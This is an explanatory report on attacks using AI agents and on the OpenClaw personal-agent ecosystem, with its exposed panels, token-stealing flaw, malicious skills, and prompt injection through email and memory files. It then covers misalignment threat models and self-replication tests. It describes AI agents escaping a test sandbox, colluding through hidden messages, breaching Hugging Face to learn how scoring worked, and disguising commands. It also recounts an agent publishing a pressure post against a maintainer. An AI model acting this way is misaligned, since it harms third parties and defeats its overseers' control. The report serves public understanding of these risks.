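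Whether a model refuses seems to depend heavily on the software and prompts the attacker puts around it. BOSSAI's operator met resistance from Chinese open models, but neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused in the Cairn operation that Unit 42 examined. The models and requests differed, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. However, Cairn's standard prompts already push the model not to refuse, so an attacker who uses such a framework doesn't have to write those prompts. The attackers in this case also added misleading instructions of their own.

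### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Most of these attackers seem to have used hosted or stolen access to a model. GTG-1002 used Claude, the agent Symantec captured searched for other people's models, and the shop campaign most likely used paid access. The telecom case could have been either. BOSSAI is the only one of the five cases where researchers found the attacks running on local weights, and its operator turned to them as a last resort.

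That is good evidence that criminals don't need local weights to do damage, but much weaker evidence that few criminals use them, because of how the cases came to light. Fagerland found the shop campaign because the attacker left control panels open, and Malbear found the telecom attack during a routine search for exposed directories. A more careful attacker would have secured the panels and directories. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels and said that state-sponsored attackers presumably know how to secure them. The Cairn operation that Unit 42 linked to Chinese intelligence came to light separately, a few weeks later.

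Developers find a different group of attackers. According to its study of attackers' techniques, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Those bans can only cover people who used Claude. The company also gets leads from partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*, which may help it recognise a campaign that started elsewhere. But an attacker who ran a local agent behind a password would escape both the open-panel searches and the developers' monitoring.

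Investigations that start from the victim avoid some of this bias, because a company can notice a break-in even if the attacker was careful with their own servers. CISA's incidents probably include such cases. But a victim usually sees the attack and not the agent's instructions, so it is harder to tell which model the attacker used or whether a person was directing the agent.

The bias could make criminal agents look either more or less dangerous than they are. Careless operators may be less skilled than the ones nobody has found, in which case the known cases understate the danger. But security companies are more likely to publish a striking campaign than a hundred failed ones, and most sell protection against the attacks they describe. Anthropic has an interest too, since reporting a campaign it stopped also advertises its monitoring. Acronis deserves some credit for describing BOSSAI's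 failures at length. Reuters' calls to victims and CISA's statement are the best checks on the vendors' accounts, but neither shows how common these attacks are.

Fraud is probably underrepresented as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse, alongside hacking, influence operations and surveillance. A scam agent may need only a mail account and a persuasive model, so it may not leave behind the hacking panels and tools that researchers search for.

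## What happened when the public began running its own agents?

Most people who build an agent at home mean no harm. The fullest record of what goes wrong for them comes from OpenClaw, a free personal agent program that grew from one developer's side project to worldwide use in about two months.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had spent 13 years building a company that made PDF software. He says he built the prototype of OpenClaw in an hour (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger*). Willison (2026) traced the program's names through its code history. It began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and later became Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name sounded too much like Claude, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

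Less than three months after OpenClaw's first code appeared, Willison counted 600 contributors and 196,000 GitHub stars. In Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish user looking back on his first year with the program recalls that larger-memory versions of the Mac mini, a small desktop computer, sold out, and that people in Shenzhen queued in March to have OpenClaw installed. The project later claimed 4.5 million new installations a week, but it published no method for that figure, which doesn't show how many people kept using the program.

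### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the owner's computer or a rented server. It connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage to whichever model the owner chooses, paid or downloaded.

Suppose the owner is on a train and asks the agent over WhatsApp to move a dentist's appointment. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a security analysis of the February code, the gateway sends the model this message along with the chat history, the agent's skills and the list of permitted tools. The usual agent loop follows, and the tools can include the calendar, the web browser and the computer's command line.

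A skill is a folder containing plain-language instructions for a particular job, often with a script. Owners can write skills or install other people's from ClawHub, the project's public registry. The agent keeps its long-term memory in ordinary text files, which it can edit. It also wakes up at regular intervals to check for work, which the project calls a heartbeat. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University, describes the agent reading files, sending emails and running commands while its owner sleeps.

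The agent acts with its owner's permissions. A hobbyist who grants this access gets a very useful assistant, but anyone who takes control of the assistant gets the same access.

### Control panels on the open internet

OpenClaw has a control panel that opens in a web browser. In January and February 2026, several security companies searched the internet for panels that outsiders could reach. Censys reported its results in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, and Bitsight's appear in Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* covers another company's search. Techzine and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* report two counts published by SecurityScorecard.

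| Scan | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Panels reachable that day | 21,639 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | Installations with a recognisable page title | 17,470 |
| Bitsight (Cruz) | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations seen over the period | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard (Techzine) | February | Internet addresses with an exposed panel | 28,663 |
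| SecurityScorecard, later count | February | Exposed installations | Over 135,000 |

These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. They also don't show how many agents a stranger could have used, since Censys found that most of the panels still required a token, a long password that the program generates. HackingPassion credits the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly with finding more than 1,800 panels, eight of which had no authentication. A University of Hong Kong alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, puts the number without authentication above 900. Neither source gives enough detail to resolve the difference.

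Owners mostly exposed the panels themselves. According to Censys, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard claims the panel is open to every network unless the owner restricts it. Cruz's set-up walk-through supports Censys, because the owners he describes had to change settings before they could connect from outside.

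His walk-through also shows why they did it. An owner who wants to reach the agent from a phone rents a cheap server and chooses the setting that accepts outside connections. The browser then shows an error that names another setting, which removes the check. The panel then requires a password, but it accepted the single letter "a". Other owners put a second program in front of OpenClaw to pass requests along, which made every visitor look like a local user and could leave the panel without a password.

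Each step is a sensible way to solve the problem on the screen. The installer showed a stern warning first, but many people clicked past it. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some of the attackers bypassed the AI and sent commands straight to the gateway.

### One click

Owners who had left the default network setting alone were still at risk from CVE-2026-25253, a flaw the project disclosed around the start of February. (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws.) According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the control panel stored the owner's token and read the gateway's address from the link that opened the page. An attacker could therefore send the owner a link that named the attacker's server as the gateway. When the owner clicked it, the panel connected to that server without asking and sent it the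 token.

With the token, the attacker could connect to the owner's gateway, switch off the sandbox, loosen the limits on tools and run commands on the computer. Keeping the panel off the internet did not prevent the attack, because the owner's browser opened the connection.

The maintainers released a fix, but each owner had to install it. SecurityScorecard found that only a minority of exposed installations had the latest version, and that 12,812 of the exposed installations in its first count were open to remote takeover. Nobody could update thousands of home computers at once, the way Anthropic can update a classifier on its own servers.

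### A registry too big to check

The agent's skills posed a different danger, because anyone could publish one on ClawHub. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that O'Reilly demonstrated the problem in January with a skill that contained a backdoor. Koi Security then audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight, according to Xataka. Agents could also install skills without the owner choosing them. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was "Find Skills", which lets an agent search the registry and add what it needs.

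OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many antivirus programs, scan the skills. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested how well this kind of checking worked. They copied the registry on several dates and found that it grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June. Human attention did not keep up, and about 78% of the June listings had no stars or comments.

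By June, ClawHub displayed verdicts from three scanners. One used a language model, one checked the code and text against fixed rules, and the third was VirusTotal. They disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. To find out which was right, two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then settled their differences. They flagged 69 as needing a human check. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the weakest scanner caught 22% of the skills that needed a check and the best caught 61%.

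A flag in that test meant a definite concern, such as a privacy problem, but not necessarily malicious intent. The 180 skills came from a pool of 276 whose exact files the researchers could verify, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry. The pair's most alarming figure, signs of privileged access in 85% of readable skills, also needs care because their detector searched for text patterns, such as web addresses and shell commands, that many harmless skills contain.

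The scanners also flagged harmless skills. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger writes that the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, and that around 460 were appeals from people whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. Tightening the scanners to catch more bad skills would probably produce more appeals, and ClawHub already relied heavily on volunteers to answer them.

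### Instructions from strangers

An agent that reads email will read messages from strangers, and any stranger who writes to it can try to hijack it with hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security consultant, points out that the attack can work without the owner clicking on anything. The agent opens the message as part of its normal work, and it may have the tools to forward private files or send a payment.

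Such an attack can last if it changes the agent's memory. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an automated scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 findings, 615 of which the scanner classed as probable false alarms. One of the remaining findings was a skill that told the agent to edit MEMORY.md, a file it reads in later sessions. A sentence added there could affect the agent's behaviour for weeks after the owner deleted the skill.

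OpenClaw's security policy counts a prompt injection as a flaw only if the attack gets past a boundary that the software is supposed to enforce, such as the sandbox. Steinberger argues that an agent with tools will run commands, and that researchers were reporting this as a discovery. Of 109 reports marked critical by the end of April, the maintainers had closed 95 as invalid.

He made a similar objection to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. According to Steinberger, the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and turned the guardrails off, and headlines then presented the results as normal. He says OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent with strangers also shares its tools.

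That is a fair reply to a test with disabled guardrails, but an agent with one trusted owner still reads email from everyone who writes to that owner. The owner can reduce the danger by withholding tools or requiring approval, but this removes much of what makes the agent useful. Attacks through email are also harder to measure than exposed panels, because an internet scan can't detect them.

### Moltbook

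On 27 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where agents were supposed to post and people only to read. Thousands of agents joined within days. Their posts included hostile talk about humans, harassment and attempts to deceive other agents, and some readers took this as a sign of what AI systems do when left to themselves.

The posts are poor evidence for that. Censys, writing within days of the launch, could not tell how much of the content was genuine and how much was performance. People could also post directly, as a Wired reporter showed by joining the site in disguise. For a time, an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site, so even a post from a real agent's account might have come from someone else.

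Even when an agent wrote its own posts, its owner had chosen its model, written its instructions and sent it to the site. An owner who wanted attention could ask for a manifesto against humanity. Language models also learn from a great deal of fiction about rebellious machines, and a forum for AI agents is an obvious place to imitate it. It isn't possible to say what share of the alarming posts people wrote or requested, because the text of a post doesn't reveal its origin and the famous examples reached the public without records that would show it.

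On Moltbook, agents with access to private data were reading text from thousands of unknown accounts. For agents vulnerable to prompt injection, this was a worse problem than the manifestos. Meta later bought the site.

### Harm to people who never installed it

Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connected it to sites for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible partners. He said the profile didn't represent him well. The news agency AFP examined popular profiles on the site and found at least one that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. Luo could delete his profile once he found it, but the woman in the photographs had no agent and no reason to check the site.

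In another case, an agent submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it in February 2026. By his account, the agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, apparently to pressure him into accepting the code. The agent's owner later contacted him anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand. The owner also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and push back when challenged.

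The personality file makes the attack much easier to explain. The agent had instructions to stand its ground, it met a refusal, and it had a blog where it could respond. But this explanation relies on the word of the agent's anonymous owner, who had good reason to play down their own part. The owner could have asked for the post, or the model could have gone well beyond anything the file implied.

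Neither Luo's case nor Shambaugh's shows that a model had a harmful goal of its own, because vague instructions, wide permissions and an inattentive owner are enough to produce the behavior in both. The cases don't rule out such a goal either, since a misaligned model might behave the same way. Telling these explanations apart would require the full logs and repeated runs of the same model with the personality file changed.

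If OpenClaw had asked Luo to approve each new account, he would presumably have refused to let it create the dating profile. Safe defaults, clear warnings and automatic updates can therefore prevent a good deal of the harm that careless owners cause, but they do almost nothing to stop malicious users such as the criminals who used Cairn.

Careless users also give criminals something to steal. Claw Times, reposting a VentureBeat report, describes an advertisement for access to the computer of a chief executive who used OpenClaw. The seller offered the executive's conversations with the agent and the company's full production database. The evidence is largely the seller's description, but if it is accurate, one person's assistant exposed the records of everyone in that database.

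### Warnings, bans and new defaults

Steinberger had warned early on that most non-technical people should not install OpenClaw. The first version under that name removed the option to run the gateway without authentication, though Cruz found people still installing the older Moltbot version. Later releases restricted what the agent could access. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that users complained about tighter limits on the agent's workspace, and that the team struggled to balance convenience with safety. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 security reports, of which it published 535 as real flaws and closed 746 as invalid.

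Chinese authorities went further and in March moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaked or deleted data and heavy energy use. The industry ministry had issued a notice about the program early in the year, according to Particle's *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger*. Meanwhile, several local governments were offering support to businesses that built on OpenClaw, and Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, assigned full-time staff to help maintain it. The restrictions covered office computers in sensitive institutions, and the public could still use the program.

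Private employers reached similar conclusions. IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a German report, relays the OpenClaw Foundation's assessment that, almost a year after launch, few organisations really used agents that run all the time and many IT departments banned such platforms altogether. Steinberger had written in April that companies were running OpenClaw in production, but the later assessment suggests that these companies were exceptions. The foundation made this assessment while announcing a product for organisations that had stayed away.

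A ban works better for an employer than for a country, because a company controls its computers and can dismiss staff who ignore the rule. The ban has no effect on an employee's laptop at home, which may hold the same work email.

### The Foundation and the state of the project

In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that the project would move to an independent foundation. Volunteers kept running it for some months. Osawa and Drew describe them in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* as torn between keeping it an experimental hacker project and making it a tool that companies could depend on. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is also a donor.

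It is unclear how independent this makes the project. OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* says that Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones, while leading a team at OpenAI that works on improvements shared with the project. OpenAI also supplies the project with computing for its models. But the code has a permissive licence, so anyone who dislikes the Foundation's choices can copy it and continue without the Foundation. That protects users from losing the program, but it also prevents the Foundation from imposing a safer default on anyone who prefers the old one.

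The first rush was over by summer. Xiong and Zhang found that new listings on ClawHub peaked in March, and that monthly changes to the main code fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June. The project then went almost seven weeks without a release before version 2.0 at the end of August. 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, counts 933 contributors and describes a much simpler installation that finds the AI subscriptions, API keys and models already on the computer and skips settings newcomers don't need.

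Easier set-up removes some of the manual configuration that led owners to expose their panels, but it also brings in people who know less about the risks. The Register complained in its review of version 2.0 that the sandbox was still off by default and that stored passwords and keys were not encrypted. An owner who accepts every default therefore still gets an agent with the owner's full access to the computer.

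In the autumn, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups and better search for installed skills. The Foundation also introduced OpenClaw Enterprise, which OpenAI had originally developed. It separates trusted from untrusted work, keeps audit records and lets a company set permissions centrally. The Foundation announced it before it reached version 1.0 and recommended it for internal trials.

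In *Chancen der KI*, a November interview with the Austrian magazine *trend*, Steinberger says he gives his private agents a great deal of freedom. At work, each agent must justify itself to a second, supervising agent before it can do something like send a file.

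## How does wide access to agent-building change the threat models for misaligned AI?

The OpenClaw accidents happened without clear signs that the agents had harmful goals of their own. AI safety researchers have long worried about systems that do, and they call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that the people responsible for it did not intend. A threat model describes how harm could happen, including who or what would cause it and which defences would have to fail. The best-known threat models for misaligned AI date from before outsiders could build agents, and they mostly concern the organisation that trains the model.

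### The older picture

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a project that builds an AI far more capable than any person. If the AI's goals are slightly wrong, it may cooperate while it is weak and turn against its makers once they can't stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued in 2008 that an AI might improve itself very quickly, so its makers would have to get its goals right beforehand. In both accounts, one project or a few rivals build the dangerous AI.

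Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote the argument out as six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems will also make plans and understand how power would help them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
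3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

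Carlsmith first put the probability of all six at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

The unintended goal comes from training. Developers reward behaviour, and a model may learn something that was merely correlated with the reward. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a developer trains an AI to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks every exit. The AI may learn to look for green arrows instead of the exit, and nobody will notice until it meets a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. A more capable system could also behave well in tests because good behaviour leads to its release. To do this, it must be able to tell tests from real use, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition of the argument.

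Safety therefore depends heavily on the decision to release. Carlsmith treats that decision as a single point, like a product launch, though he says this is a simplification. He also allows for a system that breaks out of its test environment before release, which he calls "unintentional deployment", and for small risks that accumulate across many actors.

His account extends most easily to outside builders through his three ways of keeping a system safe: controlling its objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. A developer that sells a finished product decides all three. When an outsider builds the agent, the builder takes over control of its circumstances and part of the control over its objectives and capabilities. The developer's pre-release tests cover only the scaffolds it tried.

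### Four paths that builders add

A builder can give an agent a harmful goal on purpose. In April 2023, soon after Auto-GPT came out, an anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity and establish global dominance. It searched the web for powerful weapons, picked out a Soviet hydrogen bomb and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to enlist a second AI agent, which declined to help, and the attempt had no further effect.

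ChaosGPT was a stunt, but its user typed in its harmful goal, so it didn't depend on a flaw in training or on anyone failing to notice one. Carlsmith's argument leaves this case out because it covers only power-seeking that people did not intend. ChaosGPT failed because it couldn't do much. The criminals who used Cairn in 2026 also typed in harmful goals, and their agents did break into companies, although they wanted access and information, not the end of the world. Better alignment in the usual sense, where an agent faithfully follows its operator, doesn't help when the operator is malicious, so the model has to refuse.

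An agent with a harmless goal can also do damage if its permissions are too wide. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A programmer asks OpenClaw to summarise recent problem reports on a software project and update the documentation. One report contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows, sending the programmer's cloud passwords to a stranger and deleting the project's history. Because the agent has the programmer's full access to the computer, each step looks like ordinary work in the logs.

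This can also go wrong without an attacker. In May 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. After trying for a long time, the agent attacked an internal server to reach the internet through it, but the attack failed. Builders will often set impossible tasks by accident, for example when a link expires or somebody moves a file. What the agent does then depends on how persistent the model is and what the builder has given it access to.

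Agents can also keep running after their owners stop paying attention. OpenClaw wakes up at intervals to look for work, whether or not anyone reads its messages. In 2023, an owner who left Auto-GPT running would soon have noticed the GPT-4 bill, but a small model on a home computer costs little more than the electricity it uses. A neglected agent's passwords still work, nobody installs its updates, and strangers can keep sending it email.

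Evidence of harm from abandoned agents is scarce, and it would be hard to collect because the person best placed to report a problem has stopped monitoring the agent. Researchers have also given the matter little attention. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 23 proposed attacks or defences and only two dealt with operating agents day to day.

Finally, agents that belong to different owners can cause harm together. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations agree on rules, and where there is no central authority, such as the public internet. They warn that in these open environments, groups of agents could replicate, take over shared infrastructure or gain abilities that no single agent has and no owner approved. Each owner could inspect their own agent and find nothing wrong. Moltbook was an early and fairly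 trivial example of an open environment, but agents that buy, sell and negotiate for their owners will meet in more serious ones.

None of these paths requires a model that learned a harmful goal in training. If a model did have one, wide access would make it more dangerous, because it would be running in thousands of scaffolds that its developer had never seen, and some of them would give it more freedom than any developer would.

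### Thirty builders and a million

A large number of builders matters even if almost all of them are careful. Suppose that each of *n* builders has the same small chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, and that one builder's luck has no effect on another's. One builder avoids disaster with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

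```
chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each builder independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.003% with 30 builders and 63% with a million. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

Now add a safeguard that covers 90% of the million builders and prevents 99% of the disasters they would have caused:

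```
covered:    900,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.009 expected disasters
uncovered:  100,000 × 0.000001        = 0.1   expected disasters

uncovered share = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) = about 92%
```

The safeguard cuts the chance of at least one disaster from 63% to about 10%. But the 10% of builders it misses account for about 92% of the remaining risk. The table shows the effect of improving the safeguard.

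| Million builders, *p* = one in a million | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 | 63% |
| Covers 90%, prevents 99% | 0.109 | 10.3% |
| Covers 90%, prevents 99.9% | 0.101 | 9.6% |
| Covers 95%, prevents 99% | 0.060 | 5.8% |

Making the safeguard ten times more reliable for the builders it already covers hardly changes the risk, while extending it to half of the other builders nearly halves it. A developer that improves the classifiers on its own API is only making the safeguard more reliable for builders it already covers, because those classifiers don't reach agents that run locally.

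### Where the arithmetic misleads

Builders' risks are correlated because many builders use the same few models. Suppose a popular model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a hidden flaw, and the flaw would give each builder a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. Without the flaw there is no risk. Each builder's overall chance is then one in a million, so a million builders would cause one disaster on average. If their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Because they share a model, it is about 0.1%, but if the flaw exists, about a thousand disasters follow. Shared models can therefore make disasters less likely to happen at all but far more numerous when they do. They also make a flaw easier to fix, provided the developer can still change the model.

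The formula also gives every builder the same chance, when the chances probably differ enormously. Thirty developers would reach the same 63% as the million builders if each had a chance of about 3.3%, which is 33,000 times higher than one in a million. A ratio that large is conceivable, because a developer may run tens of thousands of agents on a model stronger than any that outsiders can get, while most builders' agents do things like answer questions about parcels.

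The arithmetic assumes that the safeguard misses builders at random, but a criminal will look for a model without one. If the builders without a safeguard are ten times as dangerous as the rest, they account for 99% of the remaining risk instead of 92%.

*p* also changes over time. It rises as models improve and as builders grant them more access, and it falls when defenders repair weaknesses or when an early accident makes people more careful. These changes can greatly affect the chance of disaster. With a million builders, a *p* of one in ten million gives a 9.5% chance of disaster, while a *p* of one in a hundred thousand makes disaster almost certain. No one knows which value is closer to the truth.

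The word "disaster" also covers very different outcomes, from a leaked customer database to the permanent loss of human control, and a million chances of the first don't add up to one chance of the second. Carlsmith thinks misbehaviour by many uncoordinated systems could together amount to a catastrophe, but the damage would have to build up faster than people repair it. The formula is best for showing how the number of builders and the coverage of safeguards affect a risk, but it can't show how large the risk is.

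### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The clearest evidence against worrying mainly about outsiders is a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It was probably the most serious known case that year of AI agents escaping their operators' control, and no outside builder was involved.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation non-profit METR produced with the research group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. Most of the harmful activity came from an unreleased research model, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI had turned off the filters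 it applies to customers' requests because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet.

Some of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed among themselves. Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared system meant for installing software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

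The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the same system, and found passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had left in public. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Hugging Face had earlier found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

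Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Most of the agents already had their flags, which they could calculate from public code, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag not earned in the intended way. METR is in a better position to judge, because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face worked from logs that it recovered during the attack. But METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that any removal important to the conclusions was disclosed.

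The attack didn't even help the agents cheat. OpenAI says its version of the scorer never checked how an agent got the flag, so the agents could have handed in what they had days earlier.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had left notes for each other in May, and late that month an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same test and message system, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought the system down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. After the attack, agents spent another week working their way into OpenAI's own network before an alert on 19 July started the investigation that uncovered these events. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios,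 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

### What the intrusion says about the two pictures

In several ways the intrusion fits the older picture better than the newer one. It happened at one company, with a model that nobody outside had, before any decision to release it, which is close to Carlsmith's unintentional deployment. The behaviour also seems to have grown in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model, and that training reinforced it.

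The attack doesn't fit the more alarming parts of the older threat models, because nothing in the agents' published reasoning points to a long-term plan. They gathered passwords and administrator rights because these might help them pass a test. Carlsmith expects power-seeking to begin in roughly this way, though here the goal was trivial. Some agents refused to join in, calling the attack unethical. Others had doubts but dropped them. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

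Opinions differ on how alarming this is. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last. Schneier, a security expert, compared it to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988.

The case does show that developers' own agents can be more dangerous than those built by outsiders, at least for a time. Developers get the strongest models first, test them with safeguards switched off and can afford to run them on a huge scale. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing just to study what had happened. An ordinary builder could not have launched the test or paid for the hours of reasoning that led some agents to try riskier methods.

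That advantage doesn't last, because open models trail the leading closed ones by months. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. It has some interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide, but the hacking results for open models make its prediction plausible.

The scaffold also seems to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold. This is the company's own result from one kind of task, and it doesn't show which part of the scaffold made the difference. Still, it suggests that a model's behaviour in its developer's product is a poor guide to its behaviour in someone else's agent. Many builders write their own loop, so they start without whatever caused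 the drop.

OpenAI controlled all 1,200 agents, so it could read their messages, stop the runs and let outsiders study the transcripts. If each agent had belonged to a different person, nobody could have done this for all of them, and each owner would have seen only one agent behaving oddly. Even an owner's own records might be misleading. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, although only on a small scale.

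### Could an agent copy itself and keep going?

A misaligned agent would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself to new computers and pay for its own upkeep. Carlsmith warns that even a system with narrow skills could pose this danger if those skills are breaking into computers and copying itself.

In late 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested agents that ran on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters. The agents, whose goal was to replicate themselves, started a separate working copy in 50% of the trials with Llama and 90% of those with Qwen. But the weights were already on the machine, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. The experiment shows that an agent that has its own weights can easily copy itself, but not that the copy could keep running on a stranger's computer.

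RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, comes closer to testing everything an AI would need to do to replicate itself. It splits replication into getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, starting a copy on another machine and keeping that copy running. The best model in the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud machines and copy weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass identity checks at banks and cloud companies and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating on their own.

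Those models are now far behind the best ones, so their failures are weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026. The July intrusion is more recent evidence about some of the same skills, though it was not a test of replication. The agents found working passwords, took control of machines belonging to others and used a third party's system as a base for the attack. Hugging Face described control software that moved itself from one public service to another.

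The agents ran commands on other people's machines, but the model choosing those commands stayed on OpenAI's. Activity fell after many of the runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI could stop the remaining runs and restrict access to the research model's weights.

An agent on a closed model always depends on the model's provider. It can copy its scaffold, a small set of files, in seconds, but each copy needs an account that the provider can close. To become independent, the agent would have to steal the weights from one of the few companies that hold them.

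An agent built on an open-weight model can download its weights from a public website, so it doesn't have to steal them, which is the hardest theft in RepliBench. To stop the copies, somebody then has to find and clean each machine they run on. Money and identity checks remain obstacles, but a builder who wants the agent to spread can supply a paid server and an account in their own name. RepliBench measures what an agent can do alone, so it may understate what one can do with a builder's help.

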